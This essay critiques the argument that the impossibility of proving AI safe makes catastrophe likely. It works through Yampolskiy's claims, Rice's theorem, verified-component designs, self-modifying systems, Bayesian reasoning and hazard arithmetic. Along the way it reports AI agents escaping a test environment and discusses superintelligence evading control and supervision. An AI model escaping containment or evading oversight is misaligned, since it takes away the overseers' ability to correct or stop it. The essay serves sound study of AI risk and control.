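# From "AI Cannot Be Proved Safe" to "AI Catastrophe Is Likely": The Inference and Its Missing Premises

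## The inference and how it is stated

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. People in the field disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some writers who consider catastrophe almost certain begin by pointing out that no mathematical proof can cover everything a powerful AI system might do.

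The argument moves from the claim that nobody can certify an advanced AI system as safe in all cases to the claim that catastrophe is likely. The first claim concerns what people can prove and the second concerns what will happen, so a person can accept the first without having any view on the second. For example, nobody has a proof that a kitchen kettle will never explode, but people still use kettles. A defender of the inference will answer that a machine far cleverer than its makers is different from a kettle, because it may run for a very long time, attackers may look for its weak points, and there may be no chance to repair the damage. That is a fair answer, but it makes the conclusion depend on those differences as much as on the missing proof. Each difference is an added premise, a claim beyond the impossibility of proof that the argument needs before it can reach a probability of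 catastrophe.

### A program small enough to check

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the best-known defender of the argument. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he grants that a fixed tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and safe.

Suppose the specification is that the program never puts its mark on an occupied square. Each of the board's nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible boards, many of which never come up in play. A tester can run the program on every board that has an empty square. If every move lands on an empty square, the tester has a provable guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a system, under stated assumptions, never violates a stated specification. The assumptions here include that the computer runs the program as written and that nobody alters it. The guarantee covers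 only the specification, so a program that loses every game could pass.

"It never plays on an occupied square" is a worst-case claim, meaning that it covers all cases, so one counterexample refutes it, however rare. If a bug appears on only one board, and that board comes up in one game out of 100,000, the claim is just as false as it would be if the program made that mistake on every move.

A verifier is a procedure that takes a program and a property and determines whether the program has the property. For tic-tac-toe players, checking every board works as a verifier. For programs in general, however, Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written,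 and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

Never playing on an occupied square is such a property. Although no one can write a verifier that decides for every program whether it has this property, anyone can tell in under a second whether the small program above does. Most replies to the computability argument start from this difference between the general problem and a particular case.

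### Two senses of probability

The word "likely" in the claim about catastrophe is also ambiguous, because probability has two common meanings. It can be a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens, such as one game in 100,000. It can also be a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is that a claim is true, given what they know. A person can have a degree of belief about an event that happens once or never, and even about a mathematical statement.

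A programmer who wrote the tic-tac-toe player in a hurry might be 99% sure that it has a bug somewhere, yet think that the bug spoils fewer than one game in 100,000. These estimates are consistent because the first is the programmer's confidence that a counterexample exists, and the second is a guess at how often play will run into it. Anyone who mistook the 99% for a frequency would expect 99 out of 100 games to be spoiled.

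There is no series of human extinctions to count, so a probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, even when it is calculated from the frequencies of smaller events. It matters which claim the belief is about. A person can be 99% sure that an AI system has a flaw, somewhat less sure that the flaw will ever surface, less sure again that people will lose control of the system if it does, and quite unsure that everyone will then die.

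### Yampolskiy's statements from 2020 to 2026

Yampolskiy has argued from impossibility to near-certain disaster over several years, in print and in interviews, and his wording shifts in ways that matter.

In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy defines the control problem as the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that a workout would do them good. He argues that none of the four can give people both safety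 and control with 100% certainty.

The proof for explicit control is a paradox in which the machine is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has not followed the order. For delegated control, he argues that a superior adviser would have different values from ours and end up imposing them. He treats the remaining two kinds as compromises between these extremes.

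Yampolskiy later co-wrote *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems that lists the paradox as proven "under degenerate conditions". They note that the result covers only explicit control, and that it holds equally for human beings under orders and for a person's attempts at self-control. This is a serious concession, because armies function even though any sergeant could order a platoon to disobey. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the whole family of results that work by deduction, which includes Rice's theorem, denies 100% guarantees. The survey does not quantify the risk that remains without a guarantee.

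Yampolskiy's 2020 paper also uses Rice's theorem. He accepts in theory the standard reply that engineers can design a particular AI to be safe and need not handle an arbitrary one, but he expects things to go differently in practice. About 10,000 people attend a leading machine learning conference and perhaps 100 attend its safety workshop, so he estimates that about 1% of researchers explicitly care about safety. Even if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance that one of them builds the first general AI is at most about 9%, which leaves about 91% for "an arbitrary AI". This figure is a forecast of who will build general AI first, with workshop attendance as a proxy for concern about safety. It is not the probability that the resulting system fails. The forecast also uses "arbitrary" to mean built by researchers who aren't explicitly concerned with safety, whereas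 in Rice's theorem it means any program whatever.

Yampolskiy says in the paper that he will study the worst case, a superintelligence (a system that outperforms people in every domain) that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. He leaves average cases to future work. Worst-case analysis is ordinary practice in computer science and cryptography, but it does not cover which systems people actually build or how often those systems fail, and a risk estimate depends on both.

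The paper nonetheless draws conclusions about risk. Yampolskiy writes that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", which will never be 100% safe, and that this is "not a sufficient level of safety in the domain of existential risk". Where the stakes are existential, he sees "no such thing as partial safety". Yet he also describes a middle course, in which people give up some capability in return for some control, and says that such a system could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". At the end he urges more safety research because it can make AI safer in proportion to the effort. Both of these later claims assume that AI can be partially safe, and to varying degrees. Whether a given degree of safety is enough depends on how large the remaining risk is, which the impossibility results do not determine.

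The phrase that people remember comes next, in Yampolskiy's reply to those who defend safety research by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He argues that the probability is not tiny because, "in the absence of an effective safety program", misaligned AI is the only outcome we will get, and so we face "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". This claim assumes there is no effective safety program. Even then, he describes only the arrival of misaligned AI as almost guaranteed, and catastrophe as a possible result.

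Yampolskiy kept the passage in the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The publisher Taylor & Francis later quoted the sentence without its condition in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, an announcement of his book on the subject. Further on in the announcement, he applies "almost guaranteed event" to the development of superintelligence instead. The phrase has therefore described two different events, neither of which is a catastrophe.

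In 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Roman Yampolskiy for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilization. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy asked for the timeframe, and Fridman proposed a hundred years. Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building "a perpetual safety machine", which he said is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is. He said Fridman was really asking for the chance of writing the most complex software ever on the first try with "zero bugs", and of keeping it free of bugs for a century or longer.

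Yampolskiy gave no number in that answer. The "99.99 and many more nines" that listeners associate with the interview is Fridman's wording, from the introduction. Fridman had asked about the destruction of civilization, but Yampolskiy answered about the absence of bugs. The two are equivalent only if every bug would destroy civilization.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman pointed out that there is "a big leap" between getting a system to do something unintended and getting it to kill billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that failures today do little damage because today's systems can do only so much, and that once systems can affect all of humanity "the damage is proportionate". This means that the maximum harm from a failure grows with a system's capability, but it doesn't follow that failures will typically cause the maximum harm. Most car breakdowns, for example, leave the driver unharmed,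 even though a car can kill its driver.

He also named outcomes in which nobody dies, such as people living safely "like animals in a zoo", with no say over anything. If permanent, that outcome would be a catastrophe in the sense defined at the start, but not extinction, so the probability of catastrophe is not the same as the probability of extinction.

Two years later, on 1 September 2026, Nate Hagens interviewed Yampolskiy for the podcast The Great Simplification. Yampolskiy returned to the perpetual safety machine, now describing it as a machine that must never slip once, however advanced it becomes and whoever attacks it. Hagens asked whether he had recently changed his 99% odds of human extinction. Yampolskiy answered that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He said that people asked for their odds of building a perpetual motion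 machine will say zero, and that his own figure is not one "where each nine has connection to some property of a model". He argued that if people build general superintelligence, they will be unable to control it, and after that it is "a question of time before it decides to do something with us".

### The argument in five steps

From these statements one can write the argument out in full, with the standing of each step beside it.

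1. No general proof of safety is possible: no procedure decides, for every program, whether that program is safe. This is a theorem, provided that someone has first turned "safe" into an exact property of behaviour. For tic-tac-toe that takes one line. For "safe for humanity" nobody has managed it, and Yampolskiy himself calls safety a fuzzy concept that is hard to test or measure even in ordinary software.

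2. So there is no guarantee for this system. This does not follow from the theorem, which concerns a single procedure for all programs. The argument needs the further premise that the system in question is one that nobody can verify. Short versions of the argument leave that premise unstated. In the 2020 paper the 91% forecast stands in for it.

3. So the system will fail at some time. This is a forecast. Without a guarantee, failure is possible, and "will" takes something more. Yampolskiy supplies a maxim, which he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security: "Every security system will eventually fail", and if yours has not failed yet, "just wait longer". No record of safe operation could ever count against the maxim, since a system with a clean record simply has not run for long enough. And "eventually" comes with no rate, so the maxim yields no probability for the next ten years or the next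 hundred. (How small risks add up over long periods is a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic needs a rate to start from.)

4. So people lose control, in the sense that they can no longer correct or stop the system. Most of this step goes unstated. "Failure" covers everything from a wrong answer to an escape from the laboratory, and the argument needs a failure of the kind that removes people's means of correction before anyone reacts. Yampolskiy's remark to Fridman that with existential risks "you only get one chance" comes closest to supplying it, but it presupposes that the failure was existential to begin with.

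5. So catastrophe follows. This is a forecast again, and one that he has qualified. Loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", Yampolskiy wrote in 2020; it means that people are no longer in charge. In the same paper he compares humanity under a friendly superintelligence to babies, whose far more capable parents look after them and make the decisions. If the loss of control is permanent, it already counts as a catastrophe by definition and the step is short. A figure for extinction needs a reason to think that the machine would kill, and "do something with us" does not give one.

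All five steps also assume that somebody builds superintelligence. Hagens asked about that separately on The Great Simplification, and Yampolskiy said that AI could start improving itself around 2027 and that he did not know how long the process would take from there.

For risk, the one theorem in the list therefore implies only that no general method can show, for every program, that the probability of failure is zero. This is compatible with a probability of one in a billion or 99%. Any argument that the probability is high must rest on the forecasts and on unstated premises.

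### What the 2026 answer does to the number

In September 2026 Yampolskiy said that he uses "above 99%" to restate his claim that controlled superintelligence is impossible and to express how sure he is of it. The figure is not an estimate based on how AI systems fail, how people respond and how bad things might get, though readers could previously have taken it for one.

The figure therefore cannot serve as evidence for the argument. Someone who cites the impossibility results and then adds that a leading researcher puts the risk above 99% has given the same reason twice.

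New evidence also cannot change the figure. In the same interview on The Great Simplification, Hagens brought up an incident from the summer of 2026 in which agents run by OpenAI broke out of a test environment. Yampolskiy took it as confirmation of his 2012 predictions about escape from confinement. The incident surely matters as evidence about containment, and an estimate built from parts could take it into account somewhere around the step from failure to lost control. But the nines in this figure correspond to no property of any model, so neither the incident nor a run of excellent safety results could change it.

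Comparisons with other people's numbers become doubtful too. When Fridman introduced Yampolskiy on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared Yampolskiy's many nines with the 1 to 20% he hears from engineers who build these systems and the 70 to 90% given by some others. If the engineers were estimating how likely a particular event is, they were answering a different question from Yampolskiy's, and their numbers don't belong on the same scale as his.

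It can still be reasonable to be nearly certain that something is impossible. We can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without test data, and if controlled superintelligence were impossible in the same way, great confidence would be justified, at least about the loss of control. But conservation of energy applies to each individual machine, so a patent examiner can reject the next design without looking at it. Rice's theorem does not rule out individual programs in that way. Yampolskiy did claim in 2020 that no safe design for superintelligence exists among all possible designs, which would rule out each one. In support, he offers the "Disobey!" paradox, a survey of limits from a dozen other disciplines, and the observation that nobody has shown control to be possible, which is a point about the burden of proof.

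In one of the supporting results, Yampolskiy argues that people cannot predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that this still allows imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful, and they ask how much predictability would be sufficient. They do not answer the question, and a 99% estimate for the probability of extinction would require an answer.

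## What a missing proof says about a particular system

Arguments about AI risk often run four separate claims together:

- No procedure decides, for every program, whether that program is safe.
- This program has no safety proof.
- This program is unsafe, meaning that it violates its specification in at least one situation.
- This program will probably cause harm.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. The tic-tac-toe player shows this for the first two, since it has a safety proof even though Rice's theorem holds. The specification that a program never calls a certain harmful function can illustrate the remaining steps.

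Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and calls the harmful function if it finds one. In 1990 nobody could prove this program safe, because nobody had proved the theorem despite some 350 years of attempts. Andrew Wiles proved it a few years later. The program had not changed, so it had already been safe in 1990, when there was no proof.

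Finally, suppose a program counts up from zero at a billion numbers a second and calls the harmful function when it reaches 10³⁰. The program is certainly unsafe, but it would take about 32 trillion years to make that call, and nobody will keep it running that long.

The implications do run in the opposite direction. A program that does harm by breaking its specification was unsafe all along, and an unsafe program cannot have a valid safety proof. So if a system were unsafe, one would expect the proof to be missing. The value of a missing proof as evidence depends on whether one would also expect it if the system were safe.

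### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a widely reported argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence. For any program, one can write a second program that runs it and then calls a harmful function. The second program does harm if and only if the first one stops. A checker that could always predict whether such a program does harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence would be general enough to run any program, so guaranteeing its safety would require guaranteeing the safety of arbitrary programs.

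*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but disputes its application. Engineers routinely predict some of what particular programs will do. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. To the objection that a machine might run any program, CSER answers that engineers could in principle build it not to run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved don't require them. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but hardly anyone concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

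In an essay on predicting AI systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that people make reliable calculators even though no method decides for every program whether it behaves like a calculator.

Undecidability does not mean that any particular program is impossible to decide, either. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, considers testers that may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" but never give a wrong "yes" or "no". If a tester gives up on some program, someone can add a line to the tester that contains the right answer for that program. The improved tester will still give up on a different program, and someone can then add that answer too. So every tester fails on infinitely many programs, even though each program has some tester that answers correctly for it. Whoever adds the line has to know the right answer already, so the argument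 shows that such a tester exists without helping anyone to find it.

A writer who claims that a particular AI system has no safety proof therefore needs an argument besides the theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer one based on deliberation. They say that an intelligent system cannot know the result of its deliberation before it has deliberated. If people had a simple procedure for predicting whether the system's behaviour would stay within safe bounds, the system could run that procedure on itself and know the result in advance. They conclude that no such procedure can exist.

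It takes much less to know that a decision will stay within certain bounds than to know the decision itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a person choosing between pasta and ratatouille for dinner. That person may have no idea which they will choose and still be quite sure they won't decide to poison the guests. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum limit their argument to deliberation that changes the chance of unsafe behaviour, but this helps only if the system deliberates about doing unsafe things, and a safe system might not.

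Their final claim also goes too far. They argue that research leading to general AI would be "intrinsically unpredictable and thus intrinsically unsafe". This infers danger from the lack of a prediction, but a program that nobody can predict may still never do any harm, like the Fermat program in 1990.

CSER acknowledges that its reply shows only that prediction is possible in principle, not that advanced AI is predictable in practice. Programs can be so complex that they have unintended consequences, which CSER calls a great potential source of risk. That worry is reasonable, but it does not depend on Rice's theorem.

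### Building from verified parts

If nobody can check every finished system, developers could try to build only systems that come with a proof. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a finite set of proven models and operations and combining them only in ways that preserve the desired property. The possible combinations are unlimited, so this gives infinitely many AI systems with a provable guarantee. Rice's theorem still applies to programs in general, but the developers would build only systems for which they have proofs.

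Melo and colleagues' main example is an ordinary neural network. Each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a finite number of layers always finishes. They assume a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If inputs are L bits long, there are 2ᴸ of them, and a tester can in principle run every one through the network and the judge function. This is infeasible in practice, because even 300-bit inputs, equivalent to fewer than 40 characters of plain text, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

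An easier design puts the judge function inside the system as a filter. If the judge function returns "false" for the network's output, the system emits a harmless dummy output instead. Every output then passes, whatever the network does, provided that the network always halts. The filter takes computing time, and the dummy outputs make the system less useful. The design also shifts the whole difficulty to writing the judge function. This is trivial if the function only has to check that an image classifier returns a confidence between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether an output is "harmless to humanity".

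Loops are another problem. A language model produces text piece by piece, and nothing ensures that it will ever produce the piece that marks the end, so engineers impose a maximum length. An agent, which is a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, puts another loop around the model, so a guarantee about one output doesn't cover the whole run. Melo and colleagues want such a system to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps, for instance by using a counter. They would also like it to have few enough final states, about 32, for human specialists to analyse each one carefully. They claim only that if a system is certain to halt, people can in principle find out whether it is aligned, which it may not be.

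### Systems that rewrite themselves

All of this assumes that people use the same system they checked. An AI that can change its own code may be a different program next week, and this is the strongest reply to both CSER and Melo et al. Gumbau Mezquita developed this reply in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026).

He represents self-modification by an update rule that takes any program and returns the program it turns itself into. The safety property stays fixed throughout. He requires that the new program's behaviour depend only on the old program's behaviour, not on its code. The rule must also turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a program that never returns anything, which counts as unsafe, must stay unsafe. Under these conditions, whether the next update preserves a program's safety status depends only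 on what the program does, and the update preserves it for some programs but not others. Rice's theorem therefore applies, so no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the next update will preserve its safety status.

From this he concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and he argues that such a system is no longer general. He rejects the proposal of Melo and colleagues on similar grounds. He grants that exhaustive search can check a single finite machine, although the search may take impossibly long. But a self-modifying system might turn into any of infinitely many finite machines, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in all finite structures. He also thinks a second AI could not supervise the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would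 have to be general too, and would need its own supervisor.

The theorem about updates is sound, but it doesn't fully support the dichotomy. In one example, a program counts as safe if it returns an even number for every input, and the update depends on what the program returns for the input 0. If that number ends in 4, the new version adds 1 to every output of the old one. Otherwise it adds 10. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions, since it turns a program that always returns 4 into one that always returns 5, and a program that never returns anything still returns nothing after the update. So no procedure decides, for every program, whether the next update preserves its safety status.

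If we start with the program that always returns 2, its successors return 12, 22, 32 and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, but the last digit is always 2, so we can prove that every later version will be safe. As in the case without self-modification, safety can be undecidable over all programs even when one of them has a lasting guarantee.

Gumbau Mezquita could rightly reply that a program which keeps adding ten is not a general intelligence. But the argument then needs a reason to believe that a general system's changes to itself can't follow any pattern that people could reason about, and the theorem doesn't supply one. He accepts that designers may escape the theorem by allowing only a small, fixed set of changes, though this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. Another arrangement he lists is to stop the system after each change and check it again before it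 resumes.

His practical warnings are harder to dismiss. Checking takes time, so a system that starts to act on its new code at once will spend a while running unchecked. And for any finite schedule of tests he constructs a series of programs that pass every test at every stage and misbehave just outside the range of the tests. He doesn't claim that such a series is likely to arise by accident. (An opponent who looks for the untested cases is a different matter.)

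Gumbau Mezquita writes that his theorem "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe", and that whether a given system ever ends up in the gap he describes is an empirical question.

### What other critics of guarantees concede

Großmann (2026) makes a similar concession in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a November paper that collects results on how hard verification is. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on the hardest cases as the networks grow. For sufficiently expressive programs in general, the problem is undecidable.

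Großmann then points out that these are worst-case results. They count against a general procedure that could certify alignment under open-ended conditions of use, which is what he means by calling alignment "not solvable". They don't show that every restricted system or every alignment property is hard to verify. He defends worst-case analysis for that purpose, since a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. He also agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. He worries about rare failures because people use these systems millions of times, a failure can spread through copies, and competition may favour the wrong behaviour. These reasons are empirical claims, separate from the theorems.

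Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, accepts even more of the impossibility argument but draws a milder conclusion. She holds that complete containment of a superintelligence is provably impossible, and that people should therefore stop pursuing it, put their resources into risk management, and accept a small but nonzero error rate. She does not estimate that rate, but her recommendation would make no sense if the lack of a guarantee meant that failure was nearly certain.

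### Undecidable problems that are easy in most cases

A problem can be undecidable even if a procedure can decide most of its cases. The halting problem is an example under some definitions of "most". *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set almost decidable if a procedure can settle membership in it for a collection of cases that has density one, meaning that the collection's share of the first N cases approaches 100% as N grows. Some undecidable sets are almost decidable.

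*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013; result first published in 2006) is about Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing 0s and 1s. Each machine has n internal states and a table that determines, in each state, which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. There are (4(n+1))²ⁿ possible tables, and Hamkins and Miasnikov weight them equally.

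Their tape has a left end, where the head starts, and the computation breaks off if the head falls off that end. The procedure runs the machine for at most n steps. If the machine halts or the head falls off before any state repeats, that settles the question. Otherwise, the procedure gives no answer. As n grows, the share of machines for which it gives an answer approaches 100%.

The proof depends on how a random machine behaves early in its run. When the machine has many states, its first few moves nearly always lead to states it has not been in before. In a new state, a random table is equally likely to send the head left or right. So the head wanders like someone taking random steps from the edge of a cliff, and George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walker eventually falls off with probability 1.

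So nearly all the machines in the count break down before they do anything interesting. The proof also fails for another standard model, in which the tape is infinite in both directions, because the head then has no edge to fall off. For that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that about 13.5% of random tables contain no instruction to halt, which means anyone who reads such a table can see that the machine will never halt. They admit that this dependence on the model is unsatisfactory.

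Valmari classifies their result as "an anomaly stealing the result", his phrase for a theorem that holds for a reason unrelated to the question of interest. He illustrates the problem with an invented version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text is blank. Every C++ program has an equivalent in this language, so halting is still undecidable. But nearly all programs of a given length halt immediately, and a tester can identify these just by checking whether the first half is blank.

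Some results point the other way. Valmari considers languages in which each program has so many equivalents that they make up at least a fixed share of all long programs. For any tester, someone can write a program that runs the tester on its input and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester cannot be right about that program or any of its equivalents, so its failure rate does not approach zero as programs get longer. Valmari could not determine whether real C++ is such a language.

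Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), ask how likely a long-running program is to halt. They begin with a small machine that has eight possible programs. Two halt at the first step, four halt later, and two never halt. A program still running after step 5 therefore has a 4 in 6 chance of halting eventually, but after step 16 the chance is zero.

For a general-purpose machine, nobody can compute the step after which the chance that a program will still halt is zero. Calude and Stay avoid this problem by assuming a probability distribution over running times in advance. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any such distribution makes very long running times rare, and a program that has run long enough will probably never halt. In one of their examples, the assumed probability of a running time i falls at least as fast as 2⁻ⁱ. Largely because of that assumption,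 the chance that a program will still halt is below 2⁻ᵏ after only about k steps, plus a constant that depends on the machine.

Calude and Stay support the assumption with an argument about descriptions. A program that halts at step t also describes the number t, since one can run it and count the steps. Most large numbers have no short description, so short programs can halt at only a tiny share of late steps. The argument applies only after a far longer wait, more than 2²ᴺ steps for a program of N bits. They mention a 3,484-bit program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem about prime numbers, for which the wait would exceed 2⁶⁹⁶⁸ steps. The wait also depends on the choice of machine. They describe how to rig a machine so that a very short program tests a famous conjecture, which makes the required wait very short without making the conjecture any more likely to be true.

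We can't infer from these theorems how often AI systems will be safe, or how often people will manage to verify them, because developers don't pick AI systems at random from all n-state machine tables or all C++ programs of a given length. The theorems do show that undecidability alone doesn't determine how often a problem is hard. The same undecidable problem can be easy for nearly every program, or hard for a share of them that doesn't shrink toward zero as programs get larger, depending on how one represents and counts the programs.

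### What a failed attempt at a proof is worth

How much should a missing proof raise someone's estimate that a system is unsafe? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a degree of belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

P(unsafe | no proof) = P(no proof | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(no proof)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose someone thinks a system is 10% likely to be unsafe before asking whether it has a proof. Of 1,000 systems like it, 100 would be unsafe and 900 safe.

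Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. If a theorem rules out a safety proof for safe and unsafe systems alike, all 1,000 lack one, so learning that a particular system has no proof leaves the estimated probability that it is unsafe at 10%.

Suppose instead that proofs are possible and that somebody attempts one for every system. The attempt succeeds for 80% of the 900 safe systems, or 720, and for none of the 100 unsafe ones. That leaves 280 systems without a proof, of which 180 are safe and 100 are unsafe. A system whose attempted proof failed therefore has a 100/280, or about 36%, probability of being unsafe, more than triple the initial estimate of 10%.

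The difference comes entirely from the share of safe systems that would have passed:

| Share of safe systems that would pass | Safe systems left without a proof | Chance that a system without a proof is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 10% |
| 5% | 855 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 36% |
| 99% | 9 | 92% |

This is a problem for the argument from impossibility. If nobody could ever verify a superintelligence, as Yampolskiy claims, then the top row applies, and a missing proof has no effect on the estimate. The more completely a theorem rules out proof, the less we learn from not having one. A missing proof is alarming only where safe systems are usually proved safe, as in the bottom rows, and in those cases proof is clearly possible.

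A defender of the inference might answer that systems that can't be proved safe are complicated, and that complicated systems go wrong more often. That may well be true, and it could justify starting at 30% or 60% instead of 10%. But complexity would then be the evidence, and raising the figure again because such a complicated system has no proof would count the same fact twice.

It also matters whether anyone tried to prove the system safe. If developers skip the proof because it would cost too much, safe and unsafe systems will lack one equally often, so a missing proof should not change the estimate.

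### The record of software

Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor, are a good test case because some have proofs and most do not. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random programs in the language C. They used it to test compilers for three years and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid input. Every one also silently produced wrong code, which is worse than crashing because the programmer gets no warning.

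So anyone who predicted that an unproven compiler had a bug would have been right every time. This gives little support to the inference from "no proof" to "unsafe", because compilers are large and intricate, and an experienced programmer would have put the chance of a bug close to 100% without asking about proofs. The further inference to "will probably cause harm" did much worse. People were using compilers with such bugs to build everyday software, and most of it worked.

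One of the compilers, CompCert, handles a subset of C, and its developers have proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues' results from testing it with Csmith. Csmith found bugs in the middle end, the part that optimizes the code, in every compiler except CompCert. The development version of CompCert from early 2011 was the only compiler in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors at all, after about six CPU-years of searching (one CPU-year is a year of work for one processor). This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, since the same search found errors in every compiler without one.

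A proof covers only part of a system, however. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. The bugs arose where the proofs' assumptions about the specifications and the surrounding software were false, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

Such cases change the Bayes calculation. Suppose that 10 of the 100 unsafe systems pass because of a false assumption, along with the 720 safe ones. The probability that a system that passed is unsafe is then 10/730, or about 1.4%, down from the original 10%. A sound proof rules out the failures its specification covers as long as its assumptions hold, and someone has to check those assumptions by other means.

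When a system has no proof, every failure remains possible, and how likely each one is depends on what else people know about the system. Even the 325 compiler bugs Csmith found are not enough to determine how worried a user should be. Its random programs look very little like the code people write, so the number of bugs it finds doesn't measure how often ordinary code runs into one.

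## Repeated exposure over a long time

A flaw that rarely matters can still cause a disaster if people run the system for long enough. This is the idea behind Yampolskiy's maxim that every security system eventually fails. The maxim follows mathematically if the chance of failure stays the same over time, but a nonzero chance isn't enough by itself.

Let p be the yearly hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe in a year, given that none has happened before it. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. If the hazard is the same every year, the chance of getting through two years is (1 − p)², and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of a catastrophe within n years is therefore:

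1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly hazard | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.99% |

The formula also works for actions instead of years. If each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in disaster, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a billion actions is 63%. A hundred million people who each give a system ten tasks would reach that number. So a failure rate that sounds negligible may not be, and anyone who quotes one should also say how often people will use the system. (Establishing such a small rate by testing is a separate problem.)

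### Hazards that change

If the hazard changes from year to year, we can write p₁ for the hazard in the first year, p₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of surviving is then the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… This holds even if events in one year affect the next, because each hazard is the probability of a catastrophe in that year given that none has happened before.

Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, to 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. It never reaches zero, but the yearly hazards add up to only 2%, and the total probability of catastrophe can't be larger than their sum. Over an unlimited time, that probability is about 1.99%.

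In general, if no single hazard is 100%, the chance of surviving forever is above zero when the hazards have a finite sum, and zero when their sum grows without limit. Catastrophe is therefore certain in the long run if the yearly chance never drops below some fixed number, such as one in a million. It's easy to confuse this condition with the weaker claim that there is some chance of catastrophe every year, which doesn't make catastrophe certain, as the halving example shows.

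A falling hazard isn't always enough for lasting safety. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These hazards fall too slowly to have a finite sum, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Yet that certainty can be of no practical concern, because the risk is only about 5% over the first century and takes roughly 10³⁰ years to reach 50%.

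There is some evidence about hazard rates in current AI systems, but it concerns failed tasks, not catastrophes. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2025 analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord. He used data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and found that the agents' declining success on longer tasks fits a constant hazard rate. At such a rate, an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time would complete a two-hour task about 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6%.

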